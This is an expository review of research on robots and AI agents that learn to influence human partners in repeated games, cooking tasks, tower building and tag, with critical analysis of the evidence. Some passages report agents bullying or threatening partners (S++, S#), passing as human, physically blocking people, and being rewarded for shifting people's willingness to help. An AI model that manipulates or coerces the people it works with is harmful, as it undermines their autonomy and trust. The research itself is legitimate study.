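A likely reason is that announcing a plan makes the robot's moves easier to interpret. A silent robot that takes gate B and earns 0 may look generous, foolish or random. A person who has heard the plan knows what the offer is and what will happen if they refuse it. In the worked example, announcing the plan would raise p. It also lets the robot influence a person quickly without having learned much about them, as long as its designers have given it strategies that can be put into words.

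### Cooperation, threats and bullying

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, compared 25 algorithms for repeated games and found that S++, on which mega-S++ is based, was the only one near the top on every measure. But when S++ played with people and they could not communicate, the pairs reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. People who played each other without communicating also failed to cooperate consistently.

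Crandall and colleagues then built S#, which sends messages like mega-S++ but also considers its partner's proposals. They tested it in three studies, with 220 participants and 472 games in total. In the last study, 66 people played three games through a computer that hid whether their partner was a person or a program. Both sides chose their messages from a fixed list. Being able to exchange messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person, although it sent more hostile and threatening messages and less praise than people did.

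Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than any pairing that included a person. Crandall and colleagues explain that S# seldom abandoned cooperation once it was established and usually did what it had said it would do. Many people either broke off cooperation or didn't do what they had said they would. Those who broke off cooperation nearly always earned less as a result.

In Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way, S++ first tried to bully a copy of itself and turned to fair strategies only when that failed. Bullying did work against one simpler learning program, which S++ taught to accept the smaller payoff. Both results come from games between programs, and the bullying strategies were among the experts that S++ had been given. The results still fit the four premises, which favour whatever partner strategy brings the robot the most reward, and that can be submission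 if the partner gives in.

### Chatbots and planners

More recent experiments use language models, which can talk freely. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2. A chat before the first round of each game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. This fits the earlier finding that people need to hear a plan, and suggests that hearing it once per game is enough.

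The people in this study also tended to cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2, whereas with a human partner they tended to reciprocate. A program trained only on the game's payoffs could exploit this, since it would lose nothing by defecting against someone who cooperates regardless. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, but it was a general-purpose chatbot and wasn't learning from its payoffs in the game.

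People may cooperate more with a fair partner than with one that always cooperates. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played with language models given one of three characters. The "fair" version gave its own interest slightly more weight than the common interest, and people cooperated with it about as much as they did with other people. They cooperated less with a version that always kept its promises and always cooperated, and least with a selfish version. But each person met a new partner in each of the ten rounds, so no model could influence the same person twice.

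The best evidence that maximising reward can lead a program to influence real people comes from programs that set the conditions of a game instead of playing it. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner that recommends which links between players to make or break. In 13 groups with 208 people in total, cooperation was 77.7% by the end of the game, compared with 42.8% in groups whose links stayed fixed. Earlier strategies had kept uncooperative players apart from the rest, but the planner learned a more conciliatory approach that encouraged them to cooperate.

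Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a planner to share out a common resource among people who could either give some of the proceeds back or keep them. Its objective was the players' total return, with no separate reward for changing how anyone behaved. But the return depended on people continuing to give, so the planner learned to allocate the resource in a way that encouraged them to give. All four premises hold here, and the partners were real people. The researchers had first trained neural networks to behave like human players and then trained the planner on these simulated players, so it didn't have to learn from the real ones during the game.

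## Learning to influence from records of people

Simulated players, like those Koster and colleagues used to train their planner, can play as many rounds as the training needs, but people get tired and have limited time. The Science News article *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* points out that a program learning to work with people from scratch can waste many hours of their time, and that its early mistakes could be dangerous in a real kitchen with knives.

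Training also has to run more than once. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025), on a system that regulates people's behaviour with visual feedback, notes that tuning an algorithm's settings takes repeated user studies. It first trains a simulated user, then trains the intervening program on unlimited data from that user. But the simulated user has to make the mistakes that people make. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes getting the data from a language model instead. The model generates, for example, a description of a smoker who sees little point in preparing to quit, and predicts how this person would respond to feedback from a human. The researchers then evaluate the resulting policy in a simulation built from real people's data, so they still need records of people to check the generated ones.

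A robot can also learn from such records directly. Two people who play a cooking game together already know roughly how to cooperate, so a few dozen of their games can contain more useful examples than thousands of games with an untrained robot. But the robot can't test its guesses about how someone would react, so it has to infer this from what the recorded people happened to do.

### Piecing together influence that nobody recorded

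In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan trained agents on records of people playing a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for points.

*Offline reinforcement learning* finds a policy from a fixed set of records, without further interaction. Like other reinforcement learning, it can estimate a value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after action a in state s. For every recorded step that led from s to s′ and earned r, training moves

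Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The best continuation from s′ may come from a different game, so the agent can learn a sequence of actions that no pair of players ever carried out. Hong and colleagues call this stitching.

Suppose that in one recorded game a cook changes their mind about plating a soup and leaves the plate on the counter. In another game, a plate happens to be lying next to a cook, who picks it up and delivers a soup ten steps later for, say, 40 points. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, having a plate next to the partner is worth about 36 points. The update passes this value back to the act of putting a plate there. The agent learns that it can get its partner to deliver soup by leaving a plate nearby, though neither recorded cook was trying to influence anyone.

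Stitching can also go wrong. The maximum favours any action whose value the network happens to overestimate, and an agent that can't try the action never finds out. Hong and colleagues therefore used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty for each recorded state:

α [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

The weight α sets how much the penalty counts. The logarithm is close to the highest value of any action in that state. If the recorded action has a value of 10 and the only alternative has a value of 15, the bracketed term is about 5. If the alternative has a value of 5, the term is nearly 0. The agent can recombine what people did, but training discourages it from relying on actions they never took, including ones that might have influenced a partner effectively.

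### Cooking with people

For their first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games between people under the ordinary rules. In five more games, one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients to counters, without the other player knowing. The researchers then changed the scoring and relabelled the recorded rewards to match. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the agent's human partner delivered it. In another, a soup made only of tomatoes earned double.

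Ten people played with the trained agents. They didn't know about the new scoring, so the agents had to get them to do what was now worth more without telling them. Three other agents were used for comparison. One imitated all the recorded play, and another imitated only the ten best games. The third, trained by *fictitious co-play*, had practised with a population of artificial players in a simulator and used no human data. Each agent played 30 games of 400 steps in each kitchen.

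According to Science News, the offline agent averaged 220 points when human deliveries earned double, about 50% more than the best alternative. With the tomato bonus, it averaged 165, about twice as much as the best alternative. In one game, it put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion and plated the soup. Hong and colleagues did not find this in the recorded games, although people had put plates down and picked them up separately.

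This is good evidence that an agent can assemble a new way of influencing people from old records. But the records included the five games with the extra reward, in which a player kept leaving things on counters. Ordinary games alone might have had too few such moments for the agent to combine.

The higher scores are weaker evidence that people changed. Teams earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign of improving coordination. But a team can't deliver anything until it has filled a pot and cooked a soup, so the first 100 steps would probably earn less with any partner. Nikolaidis, who wasn't involved in the work, told Science News that he wished the researchers had better documented the behaviour in the training data and exactly how their method changed what people did.

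### Adding the latent strategy

An agent that sees only the current state of the kitchen can't tell a cook who is heading for the onions from one who is about to turn towards the tomatoes. So in their second experiment, Hong and colleagues gave the agent an estimate of its partner's latent strategy z. In LILI, z stays fixed for a whole interaction, but here it can change at any step.

An encoder f reads the last four states and gives a probability distribution over z, a list of eight numbers. A decoder then uses z to predict the partner's next action. Training maximises

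log p(partner's action | z) − D( f(z | recent steps) ‖ previous estimate )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term discourages sudden jumps in the estimate. The agent then learns Q(s, a, z) from the same records.

The kitchens in this experiment let players block each other, and tomato soups again earned double. The researchers recorded 20 games in each kitchen. They told one player about the bonus and told the other only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed player to try to influence the other, so the agent learned partly from people's own attempts at influence.

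The same ten people then played with the new agents. In one game, the agent stood between its partner and the onions, then went back to its own work once the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes. Science News reports that inferring the partner's strategy raised scores by roughly 50% on average. The agent also did better than one that received the same history without being trained to model the partner, and than a version of LILI adapted to recorded data.

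Hong and colleagues checked whether these gains came through the person by pairing every agent with a scripted cook who always picked up onions. This comes close to measuring the direct gain with the partner's behaviour held fixed. The agents all scored about the same, so the successful one wasn't simply better at cooking alone. But the script also removed most of what an agent could gain by adapting, so an agent that was merely better at predicting people and fitting in with them would also have lost its advantage. The blocking game shows influence in a particular case, but the averages probably mix influence with adaptation.

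Four states of history are enough to show where someone is walking, but hardly enough to show that the person has given up on onions for the rest of the game. The agent can still learn from the records that blocking tends to help later, but only on average across the recorded players. Hong and colleagues also tested new influence strategies and changes in latent strategy separately, and leave open whether one agent could learn both.

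### A person's own model of the robot

A designer who knows what kind of thing the person is learning can give the hidden state a definite meaning. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, studied people who steer a robot arm by hand gestures. The hidden state θ is the person's internal model of how the arm responds. Someone new to the arm may not realise that it is sluggish or drifts to one side. θ changes as they watch the arm move, and the robot can affect what they see.

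The researchers fitted the update rule to recordings of people learning to use the arm, rather than choosing a theory of how people learn. The recordings contain commands and movements but not beliefs, so the researchers inferred beliefs by assuming that a person who believes θ usually gives the command that would be best if θ were true.

For example, suppose that someone wants to move the arm 4 centimetres in one go and gives a command of 4 units. They evidently believe that it moves 1 centimetre per unit. It moves only 1.6 centimetres. If their next command for the same distance is 5 units, their belief has dropped to 0.8 centimetres per unit. A rule that predicts this drop makes the recorded commands more probable. The fitting procedure looks for the rule f_φ and the starting belief θ⁰ that maximise

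Σₜ log P(uₜ | xₜ, θₜ), with θₜ₊₁ = f_φ(θ⁰, everything seen so far)

where xₜ is the state of the arm and uₜ the person's command. In general, every new belief would require solving a new planning problem to find the best command. Tian and colleagues avoid this by treating the arm's response as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the best command. The update rule itself is a transformer, a neural network that handles sequences.

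The robot then plans using both the arm's state and θ. It executes the average of the person's command and its own, so it can exaggerate a drift to help the person notice it. Its reward penalises errors in the person's beliefs and departures from the person's commands.

In simulation, the robot corrected its partner's beliefs faster than practice alone did, and about as well as a robot that knew the true update rule. It also stopped intervening once the beliefs were accurate, except with one simulated learner that ignored small discrepancies.

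In another simulation, the simulated person wanted to put an object in one of three trays, but only the robot could tell which tray had room. The robot was rewarded for getting the object there with little intervention, not for changing the person's mind. Planning with the learned update rule, it pushed harder at the start, which changed the person's goal and left the robot less to do later. A robot that assumed the person's goal was fixed didn't push hard enough and eventually gave up. Here too, influence arose from a task reward, though the partner was again programmed.

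For the user study, Tian and colleagues first fitted the update rule to data from 12 people who practised with the arm unassisted. Ten others then guided the arm around a diamond-shaped path while software made it drift in one of two directions. Each person faced one drift with the teaching robot and the other without, in varying order, and made three attempts of about a minute in each condition.

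People's commands were significantly closer to the best ones when the robot was teaching (p = 0.001). But they did not rate their performance or their understanding of the robot significantly higher (p = 0.689 and p = 0.299). The robot was still mixing its commands with theirs during these measurements, so the results don't show how well people would have controlled the arm alone afterwards. They may have learned about the arm, or found a way to handle the arm and the teacher together.

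### Willingness to help as a hidden state

In *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026) modelled how willing a person is to help. Their data came from an online game in which a person and a robot each collected their own tokens from rooms on a grid. In every round, one of them got stuck in a room, and only the other could free them, by giving up collecting time. The researchers neither told nor paid people to help the robot.

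Each of the 540 players met one of four kinds of robot, whose behavior was fixed. The robot either always freed the player or never did, and when it was stuck, it either flashed its room to get attention or stayed silent. Being helped raised the odds that people would help the robot by a factor of about 10. Someone who would otherwise help half the time would then help about 91% of the time. Flashing had a smaller effect that could have been chance (p = 0.077). The players whose robot never helped came from a later extension of an earlier study, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

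The model has four hidden states, which the researchers labelled from non-prosocial to high-prosocial after fitting it. The robot starts with a probability for each state and updates these as the game goes on:

1. If the person is stuck, the robot decides whether to help. It gets no new evidence about the person, but a transition table gives the probability that its choice moves them from one state to another.
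2. If the robot is stuck, it decides whether to signal, then observes whether the person comes. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the states that make this response likely, and the transition table again allows for a change of state.
3. Before each choice, the robot compares the expected total reward of its options, including their effect on the person's later states.

Because the states are hidden, the researchers couldn't count transitions directly. They used *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between guessing the states and re-estimating the tables. In a version with two states, willing people might help 90% of the time and unwilling people 20%. If someone equally likely to be either helps the robot, the probability that they are willing rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. From this round alone, the expectation step would count the person as 0.82 of a willing player and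 0.18 of an unwilling one, but it also uses their other rounds. The maximisation step uses the fractional counts from all players to re-estimate the helping rates and the transitions. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle.

The model infers four states and the movements between them from only three yes-or-no responses per player, one for each chance to help the robot. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on inferred patterns of behaviour rather than verified motivations.

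The reward makes influence an explicit goal. The robot loses 15 points each time it helps or signals, and in every round it earns points based on the state it estimates the person is in. With the main test's settings, it earns about 0, 3, 14 and 41 points for the four states, from lowest to highest. The robot therefore has good reason to help now if this is likely to bring the person to the top state for several rounds.

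The researchers tested the resulting policy on 100 new people, 20 for each of five policies, in games of nine rounds. One alternative always helped and signalled, and another never did. A reciprocating robot helped only if the person had helped it last time. A short-sighted one used the fitted model but looked just one step ahead. The table gives the advantage of the learned policy over each of them:

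| Alternative | Tokens collected by the team per round | Rate at which people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Always help and signal | 0.0 (p = 1.0) | +8 percentage points (p = 0.29) |
| Never help or signal | +13.0 (p < 0.001) | +17 points (p < 0.001) |
| Reciprocate | +5.2 (p = 0.01) | +4 points (p = 0.84) |
| Look one step ahead | +6.1 (p = 0.001) | +18 points (p < 0.001) |

The learned policy worked on people who weren't in the training data, but it had no clear advantage over always helping, which needs no model of the person. Zahedi and colleagues report that their policy used fewer costly actions, and the token score doesn't count those costs. They also note that the robot's belief moved towards the high-prosocial state faster with their policy. That belief comes from the fitted model, so it isn't independent evidence that people became more willing to help.

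### Records made with a different partner

Records show how people responded to the partner they had at the time. A robot that uses those records to influence people will act differently from that partner, so people may respond differently too.

Records of people can mislead a robot because the people in them chose their actions to suit whoever they were dealing with. In an invented example, half of all drivers are willing to yield. People who want to merge can often tell which ones, so they merge in front of 90% of the willing drivers and 10% of the others. The records then show drivers yielding in 90% of merges. If a robot concludes that merging makes drivers yield and merges in front of everyone, only half will yield. The model that Tolstaya and colleagues trained on logged driving could learn this kind of pattern. More records wouldn't help unless they contained the cues that people used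 to tell drivers apart.

Zahedi and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they set the robot's behaviour themselves. But each of their players met a robot that either always helped or never did, whereas the learned policy can help in one round and refuse in a later one. To predict how people would respond to such changes, they assume that a person's next state depends only on the present state and the robot's latest action. If people resent a refusal more after being helped, that effect wouldn't appear in these data. The test on new people is reassuring about the policy as a whole, but it doesn't test this assumption separately.

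In Tian and colleagues' simulations, the robot acted at random during data collection so that the model could learn from many kinds of intervention. In their user study, the people who supplied the data had no help from the robot. The teaching robot then exaggerated the drift, which may have given its new partners experiences unlike the recorded ones. It still improved their commands, which is the most direct evidence here that records made without a steering robot can be enough for a robot to learn to influence people. However, this evidence covers a few minutes with ten people from technical backgrounds. The model also assumes that people ignore the robot's contribution, so someone who realised it was altering their commands might respond differently.

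Hong and colleagues' agents faced another change, because people played with each other in the records but with a program in the test. A cook who gives way when another person blocks the onions may be more or less patient with a program. The agents' good scores suggest that enough of what they learned from the records still applied in games of 400 steps. Conservative Q-learning doesn't protect against such a change, because it penalises actions that are missing from the records, not familiar actions that people now respond to differently.

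A robot can allow for errors in what it has learned. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024), a robot arm and a simulated person reached for objects on the same table. The robot used a model, trained on synthetic data, to predict how the person would respond to its plan. It prepared for the worst response that was reasonably likely under the model, rather than just the most likely one. Over 1,000 trials, it collided in 1.9%, compared with 28.5% for a robot without safety measures. A robot that prepared for anything the person could physically do collided in 1.4%, but took 2.6 seconds on average instead of 1.9. The study tested only simulated people, so the range of likely responses could still be too narrow for real ones.

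The robot also has to predict how the person will respond to the command it actually carries out. *CARE* (2026), a paper on robots that transport things under a person's guidance, describes systems that predict the person's response to one command and then carry out a different one. A prediction that is correct for the original command may then be wrong about what happens next.

The robot can also look for new evidence while it works. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have a robot steer people towards situations where different goals would lead them to act differently. Pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter, for example, so the robot tries to bring forward a step that differs between them. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, the robot identified people's goals earlier and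 more accurately than the alternatives. But its designers had to supply the possible goals and the ways people might pursue them. Ghose and colleagues suggest learning these from demonstrations in future.

None of this helps much with long-term adaptation. Sagheb and colleagues argue that methods based on latent strategies, including Hong and colleagues' offline method, don't account for it. Their robot keeps learning the person's policy during the interactions, so some of the data must still come from live people.

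## Partners who respond in different ways

A robot with an accurate model of one person can still be wrong about the next. Parekh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm and a person building towers together. In each round, the robot pushes four coloured blocks across a table, some further than others, and the person stacks them. The robot's goal is a particular tower, but it can't tell the person which one. One person builds from the bottom up and uses the nearest block as the base, while another builds from the top down and puts that block at the top.

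Suppose the robot wants purple at the bottom, then green, red and yellow. With the bottom-up builder, it should push purple furthest, green a little less, and so on. The top-down builder stacks the same arrangement in reverse order, so every block ends up in the wrong place. In the researchers' scoring, a perfect tower earns 0 points and a tower with no block in the right place earns −800, so the same pushes earn the best possible score with one builder and the worst with the other.

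When a robot can't tell these two people apart, each block can end up in the right place for at most one of them. If each misplaced block subtracts 200 points, no arrangement can average better than −400 across the two.

LILI and SILI learn a single rule for how partners change, and their encoders read only the last round. Three of the simulated partners in Parekh and colleagues' version of the circle task show why this isn't enough. The hidden target moves between rounds according to where the robot finished:

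| Partner | After the robot finishes inside the circle | After it finishes outside |
|---|---|---|
| A | moves anticlockwise | moves clockwise |
| B | moves anticlockwise | stays where it is |
| C | moves clockwise | moves clockwise |

The robot can infer where the target was from one round's rewards, but not which of these partners it has. If the robot has just finished inside, the target next moves one step anticlockwise with A or B and one step clockwise with C. A few rounds of history can identify the partner, because only C moves the target clockwise after the robot finishes inside, and only B leaves it in place after the robot finishes outside.

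### Recognising the rule

RILI, short for Robustly Influencing Latent Intent, uses that history. Its encoder reads the records of the last k rounds and produces the code for the coming one:

zᵢ = E(τᵢ₋ₖ, …, τᵢ₋₁)

In the experiments k was 4 and z was a list of ten numbers. The encoder is a gated recurrent unit, a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. RILI's decoder D works like LILI's but predicts only the robot's rewards. With ξᵢ for the robot's states and actions in round i, training minimises

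Σᵢ ‖ rewards in round i − D(ξᵢ, zᵢ) ‖

The training data includes A, B and C, so the encoder has to infer from the history which of them the robot is interacting with.

Soft actor-critic trains the policy as in LILI, but over all N training partners:

max Σₚ Σᵢ γⁱ E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ) ]

The only new part is the outer sum over partners p. During training, the partner has a 1% chance of switching to another rule after each round. The robot receives no information about when the partner switches or which rule the partner is using.

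### Reusing old behaviour with a new partner

A new partner may follow none of the rules used in training. Retraining everything could take thousands of rounds, and the robot might lose its ability to work with the original partners. But a robot that has already learned to push blocks accurately only needs to find out which pushes suit the new partner.

The transfer version, RILI-Transfer, therefore freezes the policy and works as follows:

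1. It continues to train the encoder and decoder on rounds with the new partner.
2. It picks between 10 and 80 varied trajectories from its records of the original partners.
3. It uses the decoder to predict the total reward of each trajectory with the current z.
4. It carries out the trajectory with the highest prediction.

In the tower task, a trajectory amounts to an arrangement of blocks. If an arrangement that worked with bottom-up builders gets a reward of −800 with a new person, training lowers the reward the decoder predicts for it, and the robot tries another arrangement.

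This choice is greedy, because the robot compares predicted rewards for the coming round only. The stored trajectories come from a policy trained to look further ahead, but when the robot selects one, it ignores any benefit the trajectory would bring in later rounds.

### Simulations with a pool of partners

Parekh and colleagues tested RILI on the circle, on a driving task in which the robot must pass another car, and on a simulated arm that tries to reach for the same goal as its partner, out of three. Each task had three training partners. They compared RILI with LILI, SILI, soft actor-critic and an oracle that observed the partner's strategy directly. RILI did better on average than the other learning methods in all three tasks, and the differences between methods were significant (p < 0.001).

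Some of this advantage can't be due to influence, because in every task one of the three partners ignored the robot, as C does on the circle.

The researchers then introduced a new partner in each task and compared the transfer version with two alternatives over 500 rounds. One alternative started from scratch, and the other continued training all of its existing networks. The transfer version adapted quickly in all three tasks. On the circle, the new partner reversed A's rule, so each kind of finish had the opposite effect. In the driving task, the new partner sometimes merged left, and the robot passed on the right using a manoeuvre it had learned with an earlier partner.

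### The tower study

In the user study, 18 people from the Virginia Tech community each built 35 towers with a real robot arm. Some worked with RILI-Transfer and the others with SILI. Both had first trained with four simulated builders that followed rules the researchers thought people would find intuitive: bottom up, top down and two versions of middle out.

The researchers told participants how to build but not which tower was the robot's goal. After preliminary trials, they worried that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they instructed six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. The robots had trained with top-down and middle-out builders but not with anyone who built from the ends in. Participants didn't follow the instructions exactly. When the blocks were close together, they stacked them at random or according to their own preferences.

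RILI-Transfer's reward settled at a higher level than SILI's in all three groups, including the group whose rule was new to it. SILI's reward kept fluctuating. The difference between the two was significant over the last five rounds (F(1, 88) = 72.06, p < 0.001). Parekh and colleagues conclude that the robot learned within 35 rounds to get people to build the tower it wanted. They report rewards but not success rates, so the share of towers that matched the one the robot wanted is unknown.

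SILI often left all four blocks at about the same distance, and people then built random towers. RILI-Transfer spread the blocks out, which encouraged people to take the nearest one first. Spreading them out probably also helped the robot learn, because it can tell from the resulting reward whether the person builds from the top or the bottom. It can learn very little about the person's rule from the reward for a random tower.

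The statistical result looks stronger than it is. The test's 88 degrees of freedom match 90 separate results, five towers from each of 18 people. Five towers by one person aren't independent evidence, because that person follows much the same rule each time. If the participants were split evenly, only three people tried each combination of robot and building rule. The difference between the robots is probably real, since it appeared in all three groups, but its size is uncertain.

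This study is important to the line of research because, as Parekh and colleagues note, neither LILI nor SILI had yet worked with humans. The tower study is also, in one respect, an unusually clear case of influence. Pushing the blocks would not have helped the robot if people had built the same towers wherever the blocks were, so any benefit RILI-Transfer got from arranging them well came from changing what the person built.

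However, this was possible largely because the researchers' instructions told people how to respond to the robot. Participants also had no preferred tower, so they lost nothing by building the robot's. A person who wanted yellow at the bottom could have reached past the purple block.

The task didn't test influence across rounds either. People stacked the blocks immediately after the robot arranged them, and the robot received its reward for that tower in the same round. A greedy robot that knew the person's building rule could have earned the maximum every time. The history helped the robot recognise the rule, but the robot didn't need to change what the person would do in the next round. There is no reason to think people would have kept building the robot's tower if it had stopped arranging the blocks after round 35.

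The tower study is therefore fair evidence that a robot trained on simulated partners can work out within a few dozen rounds how a real person responds, and use this to reach its goal. But it is weak evidence that a robot can learn to lead people to new strategies over time, as LILI did with the target on the circle.

### Separating the strategy from the rule

Parekh and Losey extended the method in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, the journal version of the work. The original RILI puts everything it knows about the partner into one code. The new version has separate networks for what the partner did and for how the partner changes:

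- **Strategy encoder:** reads one round and estimates the strategy z the partner followed in it.
- **Dynamics encoder:** reads the last four estimates of z and produces a code p for the partner's rule.
- **Predictor:** combines p, the latest z and the record of the latest round to predict the next z.

On the circle, z could represent the target's position and p the way it moves. The predictor would then advance that position by one step. The dynamics encoder and the predictor also estimate the uncertainty in their outputs, and the policy takes this into account. If it's unclear what the partner will do, the robot can choose an action that works reasonably well with several strategies.

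This robot learned continuously from whichever partner it had at the time. In a variant of the circle task, each partner moved the target by a fixed step, and the researchers drew the step size at random for each new partner. In 30,000 rounds the robot had about 300 partners. It eventually did about as well as the oracle, while LILI and SILI did no better than a robot that always goes to the centre. With its networks frozen, it could still find the targets of its first five partners, so learning about later partners hadn't erased what it had learned about them.

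None of these partners reacted to the robot, so the results only measure prediction and memory. RILI did influence a partner in a four-rule version of the circle task. When the partner's direction depended on whether the robot finished inside or outside the circle, RILI alternated between the two and kept the target near its own starting point. LILI had learned to do the same when it trained with only that partner, but after training with a mixture of partners, it finished inside the circle every time. This is good evidence that differences between partners can stop a robot from learning to influence those it could otherwise have influenced.

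Parekh and Losey also asked people online how they would avoid the pursuer and turned the answers into four new rules for partners to follow, such as moving to the point opposite the robot. All the robots did worse at first with these partners. RILI recovered to nearly the oracle's level within 1,000 rounds, but LILI and SILI didn't.

RILI also needs a partner to keep the same rule for a while. In the main simulations, the chance of a new rule after each round was 1%, so four rounds of history and the round to be predicted all follow the same rule about 96% of the time. If the chance is 20%, this falls to about 41%, and much of the history is misleading. RILI stayed close to the oracle when the chance was 1% or 5%. At 20% it did noticeably worse, but still better than the other learning methods. Even after 50,000 rounds, it also fell short of the oracle in a harder version of the arm task,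 where the partner chose three of eight goals in order.

### A guarantee for people the robot hasn't met

A designer might want to know how well a robot that has worked with N people will do with the next one. Parekh and Losey answer with a *PAC-Bayes bound*, a kind of result from learning theory that limits how much worse a learner is likely to do on new cases than on those it has seen. They rescale the robot's cost, its reward with the sign reversed, to run from 0 to 1. Let C_seen be the average cost with the N partners so far and C_all the average over the whole population. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

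C_all ≤ C_seen + √[ (D + log(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the robot's learned distribution over z and p and the standard bell curve it started from. A robot that has moved far from its starting assumptions has a larger D and gets a weaker guarantee.

With an invented value of 2 for D and δ = 0.05, the amount added to the cost falls as the number of partners rises:

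| Partners met (N) | Amount added to the cost |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.31 |
| 400 | 0.10 |

With ten training partners, the bound is too loose to be much use on a scale from 0 to 1. In the circle task with random step sizes, the researchers trained robots with 10 to 40 partners, then froze the robots and tested them with 1,000 new partners. The costs stayed below the bound and fell with more training partners.

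The guarantee applies only if the new partners come from the same population as the old ones. A robot trained with students at one university has no guarantee for factory workers. The bound is on the robot's average performance across people, so the robot could do very badly with a small group and still satisfy it. It also doesn't show whether the robot earns its reward by influencing people or by adapting to them.

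### A game of tag

Parekh and Losey then ran a version of the circle task with people. Each of 22 participants hid on a circle on a computer screen, and a virtual robot tried to reach them without seeing their position. After each round, the person saw where the robot had finished and chose a new place. In early trials everyone fled to the opposite side, so the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle to get more variety. People could otherwise play as they liked, and some moved steadily away from the robot's last position while others kept changing direction.

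Everyone played against both LILI and RILI. Both robots started with no experience and kept learning from one person to the next, for 15,000 rounds each. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI (p < 0.001), where a catch meant finishing within half a radius of the person. Unlike the tower builders, these people chose their own rules and were trying to beat the robot, so the result is better evidence that RILI can cope with real differences between people, although it took thousands of rounds of human play.

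The researchers also checked whether the robot influenced where people hid. The robot always started between the centre and the top of the circle, so it could reach people more easily if they hid in the upper half. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI (p < 0.001).

This is the most direct evidence in either paper that a robot changed people's choices from one round to the next in a way that helped the robot, but it comes from very few people. If all 22 participants played the same number of rounds, each played about 680 with each robot, so the last 1,000 rounds came from only two of them. Those two may have happened to have habits that suited RILI.

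### Independent, competitive and collaborative partners

In the other user study, 11 people chose coloured blocks opposite a Fetch robot arm. In each round the person picked one of five colours, and then the robot tried to pick the same one without seeing the person's choice. The robot received a higher reward the closer it got to the person's block, plus a bonus if the person had picked the block on their right, which was easiest for the robot to reach.

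LILI and RILI each trained for 10,000 rounds with a simulated person who switched between three rules. Under the independent rule, the person worked through the blocks in order, whatever the robot did. Under the competitive rule, they picked the block furthest from the robot's last choice, and under the collaborative rule, they picked the block the robot had last chosen. The real participants then played 30 rounds with each robot. The researchers asked them to choose a pattern of their own, keep to it with both robots and not pick at random.

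RILI matched people's blocks significantly more often than LILI (p < 0.001) and did better with 10 of the 11 participants. The other participant had accidentally used a training pattern with LILI and an unfamiliar one with RILI.

LILI picked the middle block 86.7% of the time, a sensible choice for a robot that can't predict its partner. If the person is equally likely to pick any of five evenly spaced blocks, the middle one is on average 1.2 places from the person's choice, while an end block is 2 places from it. RILI picked the middle block in 24% of rounds and used the others about as often as people did.

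How much this helped depended on the person. One participant, who seemed to pick blocks in order and ignore the robot, got nearly twice as many matches with RILI as with LILI. LILI did best with two collaborative participants who copied the robot's last choice, because they and the robot ended up picking the middle block together. RILI did even better with them. Parekh and Losey write that RILI also adapted to competitive people, although they don't describe any competitive participant individually.

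### Influence or good prediction

Most of RILI's advantage in the block-matching study probably came from prediction. RILI can't steer an independent person, so any extra matches with that person must come from predicting their choices. If it had learned to steer the others, it should have led them towards the block that earned the bonus. But people who worked with RILI picked one of the two end blocks in 41% of rounds, close to the 40% expected from random choice. This combined figure is no evidence of a shift from the left end to the right, though it could hide one.

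The clearest change in people's behaviour came with LILI. People picked the middle block in 33.6% of rounds with LILI and 22% with RILI. Two people who copied nearly all of LILI's choices could produce a difference this large. By the working definition, LILI influenced them, because sticking to predictable choices changed what they picked and earned it more matches, even though it did not work out how they would respond. A robot therefore doesn't need to predict people well to influence them, and good prediction doesn't ensure much influence.

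If RILI scores higher than LILI or SILI, the comparison can't show whether it did so by influencing people or by predicting where they would go anyway. All three robots were trained for reward over many rounds, and RILI is better at recognising its partner.

Xie and colleagues used a better comparison, a greedy version of LILI. Parekh and his co-authors didn't include a greedy version of RILI in any of their user studies. In the game of tag, a greedy version would show how often a robot can catch people by prediction alone. If people hid in the upper half more often with the full version than with the greedy one, across many participants, the likely reason would be that the full version plans for later rounds. The researchers could also hide the robot's final position from some players. If those players still favoured the upper half, the cause would have to be something other than the robot's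 moves, since they couldn't see where it ended up.

In the tower task, even this comparison would show little, because a greedy robot does no worse by ignoring later rounds. The researchers would have to change the task so that a push in one round affects how the person builds in the next.

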